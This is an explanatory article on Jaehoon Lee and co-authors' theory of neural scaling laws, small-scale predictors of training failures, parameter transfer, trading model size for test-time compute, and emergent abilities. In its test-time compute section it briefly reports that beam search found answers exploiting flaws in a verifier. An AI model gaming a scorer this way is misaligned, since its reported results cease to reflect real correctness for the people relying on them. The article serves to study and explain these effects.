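# Jaehoon Lee's work on the predictability of scaling and its use in forecasting AI progress

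## Who Jaehoon Lee is, and his theory of why loss falls smoothly

Jaehoon Lee is a machine-learning researcher who came to the field from theoretical physics. He studies how neural networks change as they grow, and what researchers can learn about large networks from small ones. According to his Google Research profile, *Jaehoon Lee*, he earned a doctorate from MIT in 2015 and spent two years working on high-energy physics at the University of British Columbia. In 2017 he joined Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. According to his own page, also titled *Jaehoon Lee*, he spent seven years at Google, ending at Google DeepMind, where he worked on the science of pretraining (the long main training run in which a model learns from a large body of data). In June 2024 he moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The page still lists Anthropic as his employer, but its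 newest entry is from that month. The bibliography dblp, under *Jaehoon Lee 0001*, lists four other people with his name. Jaeho Lee, who works at Epoch AI and has a background in forecasting, is also a different person.

Lee himself appears never to have published a forecast or timeline of AI progress. His papers are joint work. The theory below has five authors, who list themselves alphabetically and say they contributed equally, so "Lee's theory" here means the theory of all five.

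### Power laws and the steps of a forecast

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, a large set of numbers, to lower its loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Nobody could guess every next word, so some loss always remains. Researchers call this remaining loss the irreducible loss and everything above it the reducible loss.

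Training loss falls predictably as models, datasets and computing power grow. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the curve as a power law: multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the reducible loss by another fixed factor. In symbols,

$$L(x) = L_\infty + A\,x^{-\alpha},$$

where $x$ is the amount of data, parameters or computation, $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, $A$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast loss falls. On a plot with logarithmic axes a power law makes a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, but only once $L_\infty$ has gone. This matters in practice. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that fits which leave out the irreducible loss can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two.

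Brill (2024) notes in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* that exponents of around 0.1 are common across architectures and tasks. At exactly 0.1, halving the reducible loss takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the scale. Suppose someone fits the exponent on small runs and extrapolates to a run 1,000 times larger than any yet measured. An exponent of 0.10 leaves 50% of the reducible loss and an exponent of 0.09 leaves 54%, so a small error in the exponent changes the predicted loss only slightly. The same error has a much larger effect on the scale needed to halve the reducible loss, which rises from 1,024 times to about 2,200 times.

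Lee's theory addresses only the first of three steps in forecasting AI progress from scaling, which is to predict a model's loss (how wrong it will be) from inputs such as its size. The forecaster must then predict what a model with that loss will be able to do, and when somebody will have the chips, data and money to train it.

### Four regimes

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021; journal version in PNAS, July 2024), Bahri, Dyer, Jared Kaplan, Lee and Utkarsh Sharma set out to explain why the line is straight and what determines its slope. They track the number of training examples $D$ and the number of parameters $P$, and distinguish cases by which of the two is scarce.

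| What grows | The other resource | Regime | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A model small relative to the data | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Width of the network | A dataset small relative to the width | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Data | A model so large that it imposes no limit | Resolution-limited | Depends on the data, usually between 0 and 1 |
| Parameters | So much data that it imposes no limit | Resolution-limited | Depends on the data, usually between 0 and 1 |

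The first row covers a small model trained on more and more data. Its training loss is an average over $D$ randomly sampled examples, so it misses the true value by an amount whose variance shrinks as $1/D$. If training responds smoothly, a slightly different sample yields slightly different final parameters. Averaged over many possible samples, the upward and downward misses then cancel, and the remainder is proportional to the variance. The gap between the model's loss and the loss it would reach with infinite data therefore shrinks as $1/D$. The argument doesn't depend on what the data are or how the network works, so the exponent is 1 in every case. Bahri and colleagues expect this to hold for training on small random batches, the usual practice, but they do not prove it rigorously.

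Width, the number of units in each layer, works the same way. Earlier work, some of it Lee's, had shown that an infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as a much simpler linear model, and that a finite network's predictions vary around that limit with a variance of about 1/width. The argument depends only on this limit existing and being smooth.

With an exponent of 1, ten times the data removes nine tenths of the gap between the model's loss and a floor set by the scarce resource. When a small model has unlimited data, that resource is model size, so the loss falls quickly toward a floor that more data can't lower.

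The resolution-limited regime is closer to how people train real networks. A photograph consists of thousands of raw numbers, but photographs as a class vary in far fewer independent directions. Mathematicians call the surface on which such data lie a manifold, and its dimension, $d$, is the number of independent directions. A trained model in effect cuts this surface into regions and makes a separate prediction in each, and more data (or more parameters) allow more regions. The width of the regions determines the loss. Halving the width of every tile on a flat sheet takes four times as many tiles. In three dimensions it takes eight times as many, and in $d$ dimensions $2^d$ times as many. The width of a region therefore shrinks only as $D^{-1/d}$ as the amount of data, $D$, grows, which is why the exponent depends on $1/d$.

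The numerator of the exponent depends on how well the model fills in each region. For functions that never change too abruptly, Bahri and colleagues prove that loss falls at least as fast as $D^{-1/d}$, and they expect it to fall faster in the typical case. Networks built from the common ReLU unit fit a straight piece in each region, which gets the value and the slope about right and misses only the curvature. That error grows as the square of the region's width, as *Precision Machine Learning* explains for polynomial fits in general. Squared-error loss squares the error, so the loss scales as the fourth power of the width, or $D^{-4/d}$. The prediction of about $4/d$ comes from Sharma and Kaplan, who apply it in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022) to both squared error and cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

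A 40-dimensional manifold would give an exponent of 0.1, as in the example above. Halving the width of every region would take $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) times as much data and would divide the loss by 16.

Bahri and colleagues also derive the same result using kernels. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs look to a model, and for very wide networks it determines what the model learns. A kernel's spectrum is the list of its components' strengths, from strongest to weakest. If the strength of the $i$-th component falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, then a model with $D$ examples captures roughly the $D$ strongest components, and the strengths of the rest add up to something proportional to $D^{-\alpha}$. The spectrum of a smooth kernel on a $d$-dimensional surface must fall at a rate tied to $1/d$, so the two arguments agree. In this linear setting, loss also falls with the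 same exponent for data and parameters. Bi and Calhoun (2025) extend the kernel argument in *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* and also conclude that the slope depends on the data, with loss falling faster when the spectrum is steeper.

### How the theory fared in tests

The cleanest test used a "teacher" network to generate artificial data for a "student" to learn. The experimenter can then set the dimension of the data by changing the teacher's number of inputs, and can generate as many examples as needed. The students' exponents closely matched $4/d$, whether the dataset or the model was growing.

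The variance-limited prediction also did well, and it was tested on real datasets. Bahri and colleagues trained models of around a thousand parameters on much larger datasets, and very wide networks on about a hundred examples. The exponents were close to 1 across several datasets, architectures and types of loss. However, these set-ups were deliberately extreme and very different from a commercial training run.

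The resolution-limited prediction was much less convincing on standard image datasets. Bahri and colleagues plotted each dataset's estimated dimension against the measured exponent and described the relationship as "less clear". Two further experiments support the idea indirectly. Merging the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, into broader ones changed performance but not the exponent. Adding random noise to the images of CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories, changed the exponent markedly. Both results are what one would expect if the network mostly learns the shape of the input data, regardless of the labels. But the exponent also rose with the network's width up to a critical point, so it does not depend on the data alone.

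The theory gives a reason to expect the line to continue, and some conditions under which it should not. The slope depends on the data, so a change in the data can change the slope. The line should also stay straight only while training remains in one regime. If someone keeps adding data to a fixed model, training will eventually move from the resolution-limited regime to the variance-limited one, and the curve will flatten towards the lowest loss that model can reach.

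However, the theory could not be used to compute a language model's exponent in advance. That would take a reliable estimate of the dimension of text, and the relation between dimension and exponent was already imprecise for images. In practice, researchers still had to train a series of models and measure the exponent. Bahri and colleagues say that measured exponents let people estimate the gains from scale, but that it takes "orders of magnitude more scale for constant-factor improvements".

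### Rival explanations

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) narrow the theory in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* by adding training time. In their model, a network approaches its infinite-width behaviour at the rate 1/width early in training, as in the experiments of Bahri and colleagues. Late in training the rate becomes width$^{-c}$, where $c$ depends on the architecture and the task, so the universal exponent holds only early on. They also conclude that, as compute increases, the number of training steps should grow faster than the number of parameters.

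A more basic disagreement is about whether a smooth surface is the right picture. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues suppose that knowledge comes in discrete chunks, which a network learns in order of how often they are useful. If those frequencies follow a power law, so does the loss. Brill objects that such theories show how power laws in data can produce power laws in loss, but don't explain why data from so many different domains should have that structure. He tries to explain it with percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly connected points form clusters. He links neighbouring data points whenever the same rule handles both. With few links, the data form many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, which reproduces the discrete chunks. With many links, one giant cluster dominates and the manifold theory applies, so both pictures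 could be right for different data.

Brill's model also predicts an exponent of 0.5 for data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of language models measured 0.28, and a later reanalysis of the same runs got 0.37. Brill sees the difference as possible room for improvement, but it could equally mean that his model is wrong, since he tested it only on simulated clusters, using a simple method that predicts from the nearest known example.

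The most direct advance on the 2021 paper comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They do what Bahri and colleagues could not and derive a language model's data exponent from properties of the text. The reasoning is short:

- The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$.
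- A sample of $P$ tokens (here $P$ counts data, not parameters) contains noise of about $P^{-1/2}$, which drowns any weaker correlation. The furthest distance from which a model can learn anything useful therefore grows as $P^{1/(2\beta)}$.
- Seeing further back makes the next token less uncertain, and the remaining uncertainty falls as $n^{-\gamma}$.
- Putting these together, the reducible loss falls as $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$.

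For TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$, which predicts an exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, drawn from Wikipedia, the prediction is 0.141. Models trained from scratch on each dataset matched these predictions within error. This qualifies the claim that nobody can know the exponent beforehand, but only partly. Measuring $\gamma$ requires a well-trained model, and the tests reached back only a few tens of tokens, while leading models have contexts of 100,000 or more. They leave open whether the formula holds at that scale.

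All of these theories attribute the slope to the data. Beren Millidge states that view most bluntly in his essay *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), though he calls the essay "pretty uncertain". Barkeshli and colleagues have evidence against the common version of this view, in which the loss inherits a power law already present in the data. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next step of a random walk on a randomly wired graph of about 8,000 points. Neither the walks nor the graph contains a power law, but the loss still followed one, with exponents of about 0.75 for data and 1.03 for parameters. They also doubt that theories built on linear models and squared error carry over to predicting text. The kernel half of Lee's theory looks more vulnerable to these criticisms than the manifold half, which assumes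 smoothness rather than power laws, though a random graph has no obvious smooth surface either.

Liu and Gore (2026) go furthest in the other direction in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that generic features of today's networks fix the exponents, and that the data change only the constants in front. One such feature is softmax, which turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. When the right answer is a sharply peaked distribution, softmax slows the last stretch of learning, and loss falls as the one-third power of training time. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds the same exponent in toy models with softmax in a middle layer. A second feature is width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* attributes loss falling as 1/width to the overlap when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Bahri and colleagues also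 had a 1/width law, but from random scatter around a limit, so a matching exponent alone cannot show which mechanism is at work.

Liu and Gore add a similar 1/depth term for the number of layers and get exponents of 1/3 for parameters, 1/3 for data, and 1/6 for computation when it is divided optimally between model size and data. Halving the reducible loss would then take 64 times the computation. Their formula fits three published families of language models well, but they mostly fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the constants. They present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more checking.

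The disagreement affects extrapolation. Over a 1,000-fold increase in data, the WikiText exponent of 0.141 leaves 38% of the reducible loss, while an exponent of 1/3 leaves 10%. A laboratory that changes its mix of text has to measure the slope again if the slope depends on the data, but only the constants if Liu and Gore are right. They suggest that both accounts may hold at different stages, with exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 matching early training, when a model's predictions are still vague, and the steeper one-third law taking over once the predictions sharpen. A line fitted only to the early stage would then predict too high a loss for the later one.

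## Lee's experiments on small training runs and test-time compute

A fitted power law predicts the loss of a large run only if that run goes as well as the small ones did. But training can break down at a size nobody has tried before, and a setting that works for small models may not work for larger ones. At Google DeepMind, Lee co-wrote two papers on these problems, and another on how far a small model can make up for its size by using more computation on each answer. Today's best models are far more capable than the ones in these papers, so the methods now matter more than the scores.

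### Predicting a failed run

Teams training large transformers had reported runs that failed with settings that worked well in smaller models. Most researchers can't afford to reproduce such failures at full size. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that researchers can reproduce the same failures in small models by raising the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters.

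One of these failures starts in attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on the others. Attention computes a raw score, called a logit, for each pair of tokens, and softmax turns the logits into weights. If the logits grow very large, nearly all the weight goes to a single token and training breaks down. A known remedy, qk-layernorm, rescales the two vectors that produce each logit. Wortsman and colleagues found that larger models failed at lower learning rates without qk-layernorm, but with it they trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.3.

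To predict a failure, they recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer after 2,000 training steps, for many combinations of model size and learning rate. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to the largest logit against model size. Every run whose largest logit exceeded about 10,000 had diverged, meaning that its loss rose sharply instead of falling. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve crossed 10,000 at the next model size, 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that model without the remedy, and it diverged. Its largest logit was also close to the value on the curve.

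This forecast was made before the run, about something that a plot of loss against size doesn't show. But it was a single forecast, one step up in size, and its danger threshold came from runs that had already failed. Wortsman and colleagues made a start on finding the threshold without failures by forcing logits of a chosen size into a model of 10 million parameters. Loss got worse when the logits were around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was higher than the loss of a stripped-down model with no attention at all. They studied only slow divergence and left out sudden loss spikes, from which a run often recovers, so a reassuring trend in the logits doesn't rule out every kind of instability.

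The same approach exposed a bad default in AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimizer. An optimizer uses gradients, which give the direction and strength of the change each parameter needs. Adam divides a running average of the gradient, $v$, by a running measure of its size:

$$\text{step} \propto \frac{v}{\sqrt{u}+\epsilon},$$

where $u$ averages the squared gradient and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, the step hardly depends on how large the gradients are, as long as they are much larger than $\epsilon$. But typical gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, and in the largest runs they approached the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$. At that point the steps become too small and layers stop learning properly. In a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss,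 while raising it to $10^{-6}$ made training diverge.

### Mistakes that small models hide

A laboratory usually trains its largest model only once, so it has to choose the settings on small models and carry them over. It does this with a parameterization, a rule for how the starting weights, multipliers and learning rates change as a network gets wider. Researchers derive the exponents in the rule from theory and find the constants by experimenting on small models.

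*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) explains how a wrong exponent can go unnoticed. In a network of width $n$ under one common set-up, the learning rate should fall as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the hidden layers and as $1/n$ for the final layer. Most teams use one learning rate for the whole network. If they make the network 16 times wider, the hidden layers need a quarter of the old rate and the final layer a sixteenth, so a shared rate that is right for one is off by a factor of 4 for the other. A rate set for the hidden layers makes the final layer's outputs blow up, while a rate set for the final layer is so low that the hidden layers barely learn. If they only double the width, the mismatch is a factor of about 1.4, which other effects can easily mask.

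Small runs could therefore fall on a straight line even if the setup has a fault that appears only in larger runs. The large run would then miss its predicted loss even if the $1/d$ theory were right about the data. Everett and colleagues conclude that researchers need to understand these exponents instead of "relying solely on extrapolation of empirical results".

The theory depends on alignment, the degree to which a layer's parameters point in the same direction as its inputs. Each unit in a layer adds up $n$ products of a parameter and an input. If the two are unrelated, positive and negative products mostly cancel and the sum grows as $\sqrt{n}$. If training has aligned them, the sum grows as $n$, and the learning rate must be lower by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ to compensate. Earlier theory had assumed strong alignment. Everett and colleagues measured alignment during training and found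 that it was usually intermediate and varied widely, so they tried the exponents derived from assuming strong alignment and those derived from assuming none.

Everett and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models with three optimizers, four parameterizations and 14 widths, from 9.9 million to 26.8 billion parameters. With Adam, and with exponents that assumed full alignment, the best base learning rate hardly changed with width in three of the four parameterizations, but it drifted in the fourth, mean-field. Hidden-layer gradients shrink fastest with width in mean-field, as $1/n^{1.5}$, so the $\epsilon$ problem appears there first, and correcting $\epsilon$ helped. The researchers also proposed a version of Adam that needs no $\epsilon$.

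Lee and his co-authors tuned a separate learning-rate multiplier for each type of layer (input, hidden and final) at a width of 1,024 and reused them at every other width. This lowered the loss substantially across sizes, except in the largest mean-field models.

Earlier work had credited successful transfer to one parameterization, muP. Everett and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair because muP used a separate learning rate for each layer and the standard parameterization did not. When they used per-layer learning rates for both, the standard parameterization performed clearly better. A standard model with 15.3 billion parameters had a lower loss than a muP model with 26.8 billion. A scaling curve therefore describes a particular training recipe, and a forecaster who looks only at model size can miss gains this large.

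For some parameterizations, the exponents that assumed no alignment gave a slightly lower loss but transferred poorly. The best base learning rate fell steeply as the network got wider, so anyone using those exponents would have to find it again at each size.

The main experiments varied only width. Every model had eight transformer blocks and trained for 50,000 steps, whereas laboratories in practice increase width, depth, batch size and training length together. When Everett and colleagues lengthened training along with width, the learning rates apparently had to fall faster. They describe how to scale all of these together as an open problem.

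### How far small runs can predict larger ones

Many researchers have concluded that models below about 100 million parameters are too small to give reliable scaling laws. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute the unreliability to poor tuning. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million, varying how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations they saw no law, and with 16 they still couldn't fit one reliably. A law was clearly visible with 64, but it became accurate only with 256. Such a search is practical because 1,024 runs with 34 million parameters use only as much compute as one run with a billion.

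Larger models needed less of this effort. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Wortsman and colleagues found that sensitivity to the learning rate rises with size, but they used a different measure. They averaged the damage over a fixed range of learning rates, including very high ones, while Lourie and colleagues counted how many settings were nearly as good as the best. Both findings can hold because a larger model can have more good settings and still fail more badly at the extremes.

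Even Lourie and colleagues' well-tuned laws were reliable only over roughly a tenfold increase in model size. Beyond that, laws fitted to different samples of small runs diverged, mainly because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied so much. In one comparison of two transformer designs, the fitted curves implied that the second would eventually overtake the first if each had its own estimate of the irreducible loss, but that the first would stay ahead if they shared one. The small runs provided almost no evidence for choosing between these forecasts.

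Errors in the exponent also cause uncertainty, which *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes as growing with the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs. A small error changes the predicted loss only slightly, even at a thousand times the pilot scale, but it adds to the uncertainty that already comes from the irreducible loss.

Careful fits can still be very accurate. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a scaling law for models of particle collisions to 136 combinations of model size and compute budget, with a separate learning-rate search for each. The law predicted the losses of five later models with an average error of 0.26% and a maximum of 0.66%. These are percentages of the total loss, and the errors would be larger as a share of the reducible loss.

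*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) gives a similar range for success rates on tasks. On one benchmark, forecasts were useful if the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's pretraining compute. When the fit included only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted numbers became unreliable. The two limits are roughly the same, because a model ten times larger needs about a hundred times the compute if its training data grow in proportion.

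### Exchanging model size for test-time compute

All of these predictions concern pretraining. A developer can also spend computation after training by letting a model make many attempts at a question or revise its answer. Snell, Lee, Xu and Kumar (2024) asked when this is a better use of computation than training a larger model, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*.

Lee and his coauthors tested a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. In one set of experiments, the model searched for an answer using a verifier, a second model that scores each step of a solution. The simplest search, best-of-N, generates $N$ complete answers and picks the one with the best score. Beam search scores partial solutions and continues only the promising ones. In another set, a version of the model with extra training revised its own answers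 and could see up to four earlier attempts. Without a safeguard, it turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones.

Snell and colleagues measured difficulty from the model's point of view. They sampled 2,048 answers to each question, worked out the share that were right, and sorted the questions into five equal bins from easiest to hardest. The best method depended on the bin:

- In the two easiest bins, beam search did worse as its budget grew, probably because it found answers that exploited flaws in the verifier.
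- In the third and fourth bins, beam search consistently beat best-of-N.
- In the hardest bin, no method made much progress.

By choosing the best method for each bin, they could roughly match best-of-N with a quarter of the computation.

They then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, at equal total cost. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D_{\text{pre}}$ tokens takes about $6ND_{\text{pre}}$ operations, and generating $D_{\text{inf}}$ tokens takes about $2ND_{\text{inf}}$. A model with $M$ times the parameters multiplies both costs by $M$. If the small model spends the whole difference on answering questions, it can use $k$ times its normal inference compute, where

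$$6ND_{\text{pre}} + k\cdot 2ND_{\text{inf}} = M\,(6ND_{\text{pre}} + 2ND_{\text{inf}}).$$

Solving for $k$ gives

$$k = M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}, \qquad R = \frac{D_{\text{inf}}}{D_{\text{pre}}}.$$

For $M = 14$, the three cases in the study come out as follows.

| Tokens generated per pretraining token ($R$) | Inference compute available to the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | About 258 times normal |
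| 0.79 | About 63 times normal |
| 22 | About 16 times normal |

The compute saved on training is divided among all the questions the model answers. This allows much more compute per question when there are few questions, but with heavy use it adds little to the factor of 14 gained because each token takes less compute.

The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions, and sometimes on those in the fourth bin when $R$ was low. With heavy use, it still did better on the easy questions but did worse on the harder ones. In the hardest bin, extra pretraining was the better use of compute. Snell and colleagues therefore conclude that the two kinds of compute are not interchangeable one for one.

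The comparison favoured the small model in several ways. The larger model gave a single answer to each question, with no extra test-time compute. It was also trained on the same amount of data as the small one, although increasing both data and parameters would normally have been a better use of the extra pretraining compute. Snell and colleagues left out the compute needed to measure difficulty, which took eight times as many samples as their largest search budget of 256, though they note that a real system could reuse some of that work. Their formula also leaves out the compute used to train the verifier and the revising model.

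### Tests on newer models

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, repeated the search experiments with newer open models. With a well-chosen search, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, although the larger model again answered only once. The researchers criticised the five equal difficulty bins because a strong model may find almost every problem easy. One model with 72 billion parameters solved 76.2% of the problems more than 80% of the time, so most of its "harder" bins would have contained easy questions. Search also sometimes did worse than taking the most common answer when the verifier had been trained on another model's answers.

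Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have increasingly trained models to reason at length before answering, which builds much of the test-time compute into the model. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models, six of them reasoning models, on difficult maths and science questions. Widening a beam search either made no difference or lowered accuracy. The search followed the text to which the model assigned the highest probability and used no separate verifier, so the result doesn't directly contradict Snell and colleagues' result.

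The value of longer reasoning depended on the model. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right 45% of the time when it reasoned at length and 22% when it was brief. DeepSeek-R1 was right 48% of the time when it reasoned at length and 61% when it was brief. Agarwal and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how developers trained the models after pretraining. If so, a trend in test-time compute from one family of models may not hold for another.

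The benefit of test-time compute also depends on the task. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on 14 reasoning models. This is consistent with the expectation of Snell and colleagues, who chose maths because they thought extra computation would help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that places models on a common scale of ability, the gains from a larger thinking budget shrink faster on spatial and intuitive tasks than on logical ones. Moving from a low to a medium budget added 0.42 points on spatial and intuitive tasks, and the next step up added only 0.12 to 0.13. On logical tasks, the same two steps added 0.31 and 0.26.

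*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that, among models that handle both images and text, small but capable ones benefit most from extra test-time computation, and that some with 4 billion parameters can outperform a model eight times larger. On a test of pure perception, however, the extra computation lowered accuracy.

The exchange formula counts operations, so it also leaves out how long people have to wait. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that one model needed nine times as many tokens to reach a given accuracy with many parallel attempts as with a single long chain of reasoning. Yet the parallel attempts finished 1.6 times faster, because a chip can work on them all at once. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, saw accuracy level off as small reasoning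 models spent more time on each problem. They also found that using four chips instead of one made a model with 14 billion parameters only 1.7 times faster.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add training data, which Snell and colleagues had set aside, and choose the number of parameters, the amount of data and the number of attempts together. They count a question as solved if any of $k$ attempts is right, which happens with probability $1-(1-p)^k$ when each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. They model the whole spread of difficulty across questions because the average of $p$ is not enough to predict the result. If every question has a 50% chance, ten attempts will solve 99.9% of them. If half the questions are certain to be solved and half are impossible, the average is the same, but ten attempts will still solve only 50%.

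Roberts and colleagues recommend training much smaller models on much more data than the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter prescribes. They trained several such models, which beat conventionally sized ones at equal inference budgets and kept this advantage after further training on specific tasks. The measure assumes that something can recognise a correct attempt, which is realistic for computer-checked proofs but harder to satisfy where users must rely on a verifier. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, but Roberts and colleagues extend their curves to $10^{25}$ operations. That is more than 10,000 times the compute of their largest fitted run, and far beyond the hundredfold range in which forecasts of success rates had proved useful.

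## Smooth loss curves and abilities that appear suddenly

A forecaster who knows a future model's loss still has to work out what the model will be able to do. Bahri and colleagues touch on this problem in the closing discussion of the 2021 preprint of their theory. They suggest that truly non-trivial progress might have to occur "modulo scale", meaning through improvements that don't simply extrapolate how existing models behave. By that standard, a larger model whose loss exactly matches the prediction isn't much of an advance.

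They add that the right combination of better algorithms, models and datasets could perhaps lead to "emergent" behaviour at new scales. Their example is GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI that could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. These remarks are short and tentative, and the theory predicts only an average loss, not emergent behaviour.

That average covers every token in a large body of text, and very few are answers to arithmetic problems. A model can therefore get much better at arithmetic while its average loss hardly changes. Loss also responds to changes in probability that make little difference to the model's answers. Raising the probability of the right answer from 1% to 10% halves the loss on that answer, but the model will still usually be wrong.

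### Abilities that small models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. Scores on such an ability stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rise sharply. The paper collects dozens of examples, many from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests for language models. Lee lists himself on his homepage as a core contributor to BIG-bench.

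In one BIG-bench test, models had to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about $2 \times 10^{22}$ training operations. LaMDA, a family of Google models, needed 68 billion parameters and about $10^{23}$ operations. The threshold therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues think better training data could lower it.

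A flat curve can also mislead experts. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later scored well above chance at 540 billion parameters without such a redesign.

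Some techniques also start to help only above a certain model size. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering began to help only at around 100 billion parameters. In one study, training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only much larger ones. Another group soon got the same benefit from smaller models with a different design, so a threshold found in one set of experiments may not hold in another.

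Wei and colleagues also measured loss on six of the BIG-bench tasks and found that it was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and earns a mark only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

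$$\text{chance of a fully correct answer} = p^L.$$

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

When accuracy on single tokens rises from 80% to 99%, an increase of about a quarter, the all-or-nothing score rises eightfold. A model with 50% accuracy on single tokens has learned a good deal about the task, but it would produce a perfect answer only about once in 1,000 attempts, so it would probably score zero on a test with a few hundred questions.

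Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with GPT-3 models. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of requiring a perfect answer, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. They also wrote many more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance when only perfect answers counted. However, they had only four model sizes, and the largest was 26 times bigger than the next, so they could have missed a fairly abrupt change between those two.

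Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-bench as a whole and found that more than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence occurred under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer. The other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, and nothing otherwise. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. They also created apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

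The formula does not make every curve sharp, though. A token's probability is $e$ raised to minus its loss, so the chance of a perfect ten-token answer is $e^{-10 \times \text{loss}}$. If the loss on those tokens fell with an exponent of 0.1, which is common for overall loss, ten times as many parameters would raise an 11% chance of a perfect answer only to 17%. A sharp jump requires the loss on the task's tokens to fall much faster. So even where the scoring rule explains the shape of the curve, a forecaster can't assume that the task's loss falls with the same exponent as the overall loss.

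### When a smoother score helps a forecaster

The choice of scoring rule explains some of the published jumps but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots scores against pretraining loss on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on C-Eval, a similar Chinese test. Performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved, whether it was measured by accuracy, the probability of the right option or the Brier score. Charlie Snell, who worked with Lee on test-time compute, found a similar pattern with a different team. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues saw jumps in the probability of the right answer on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

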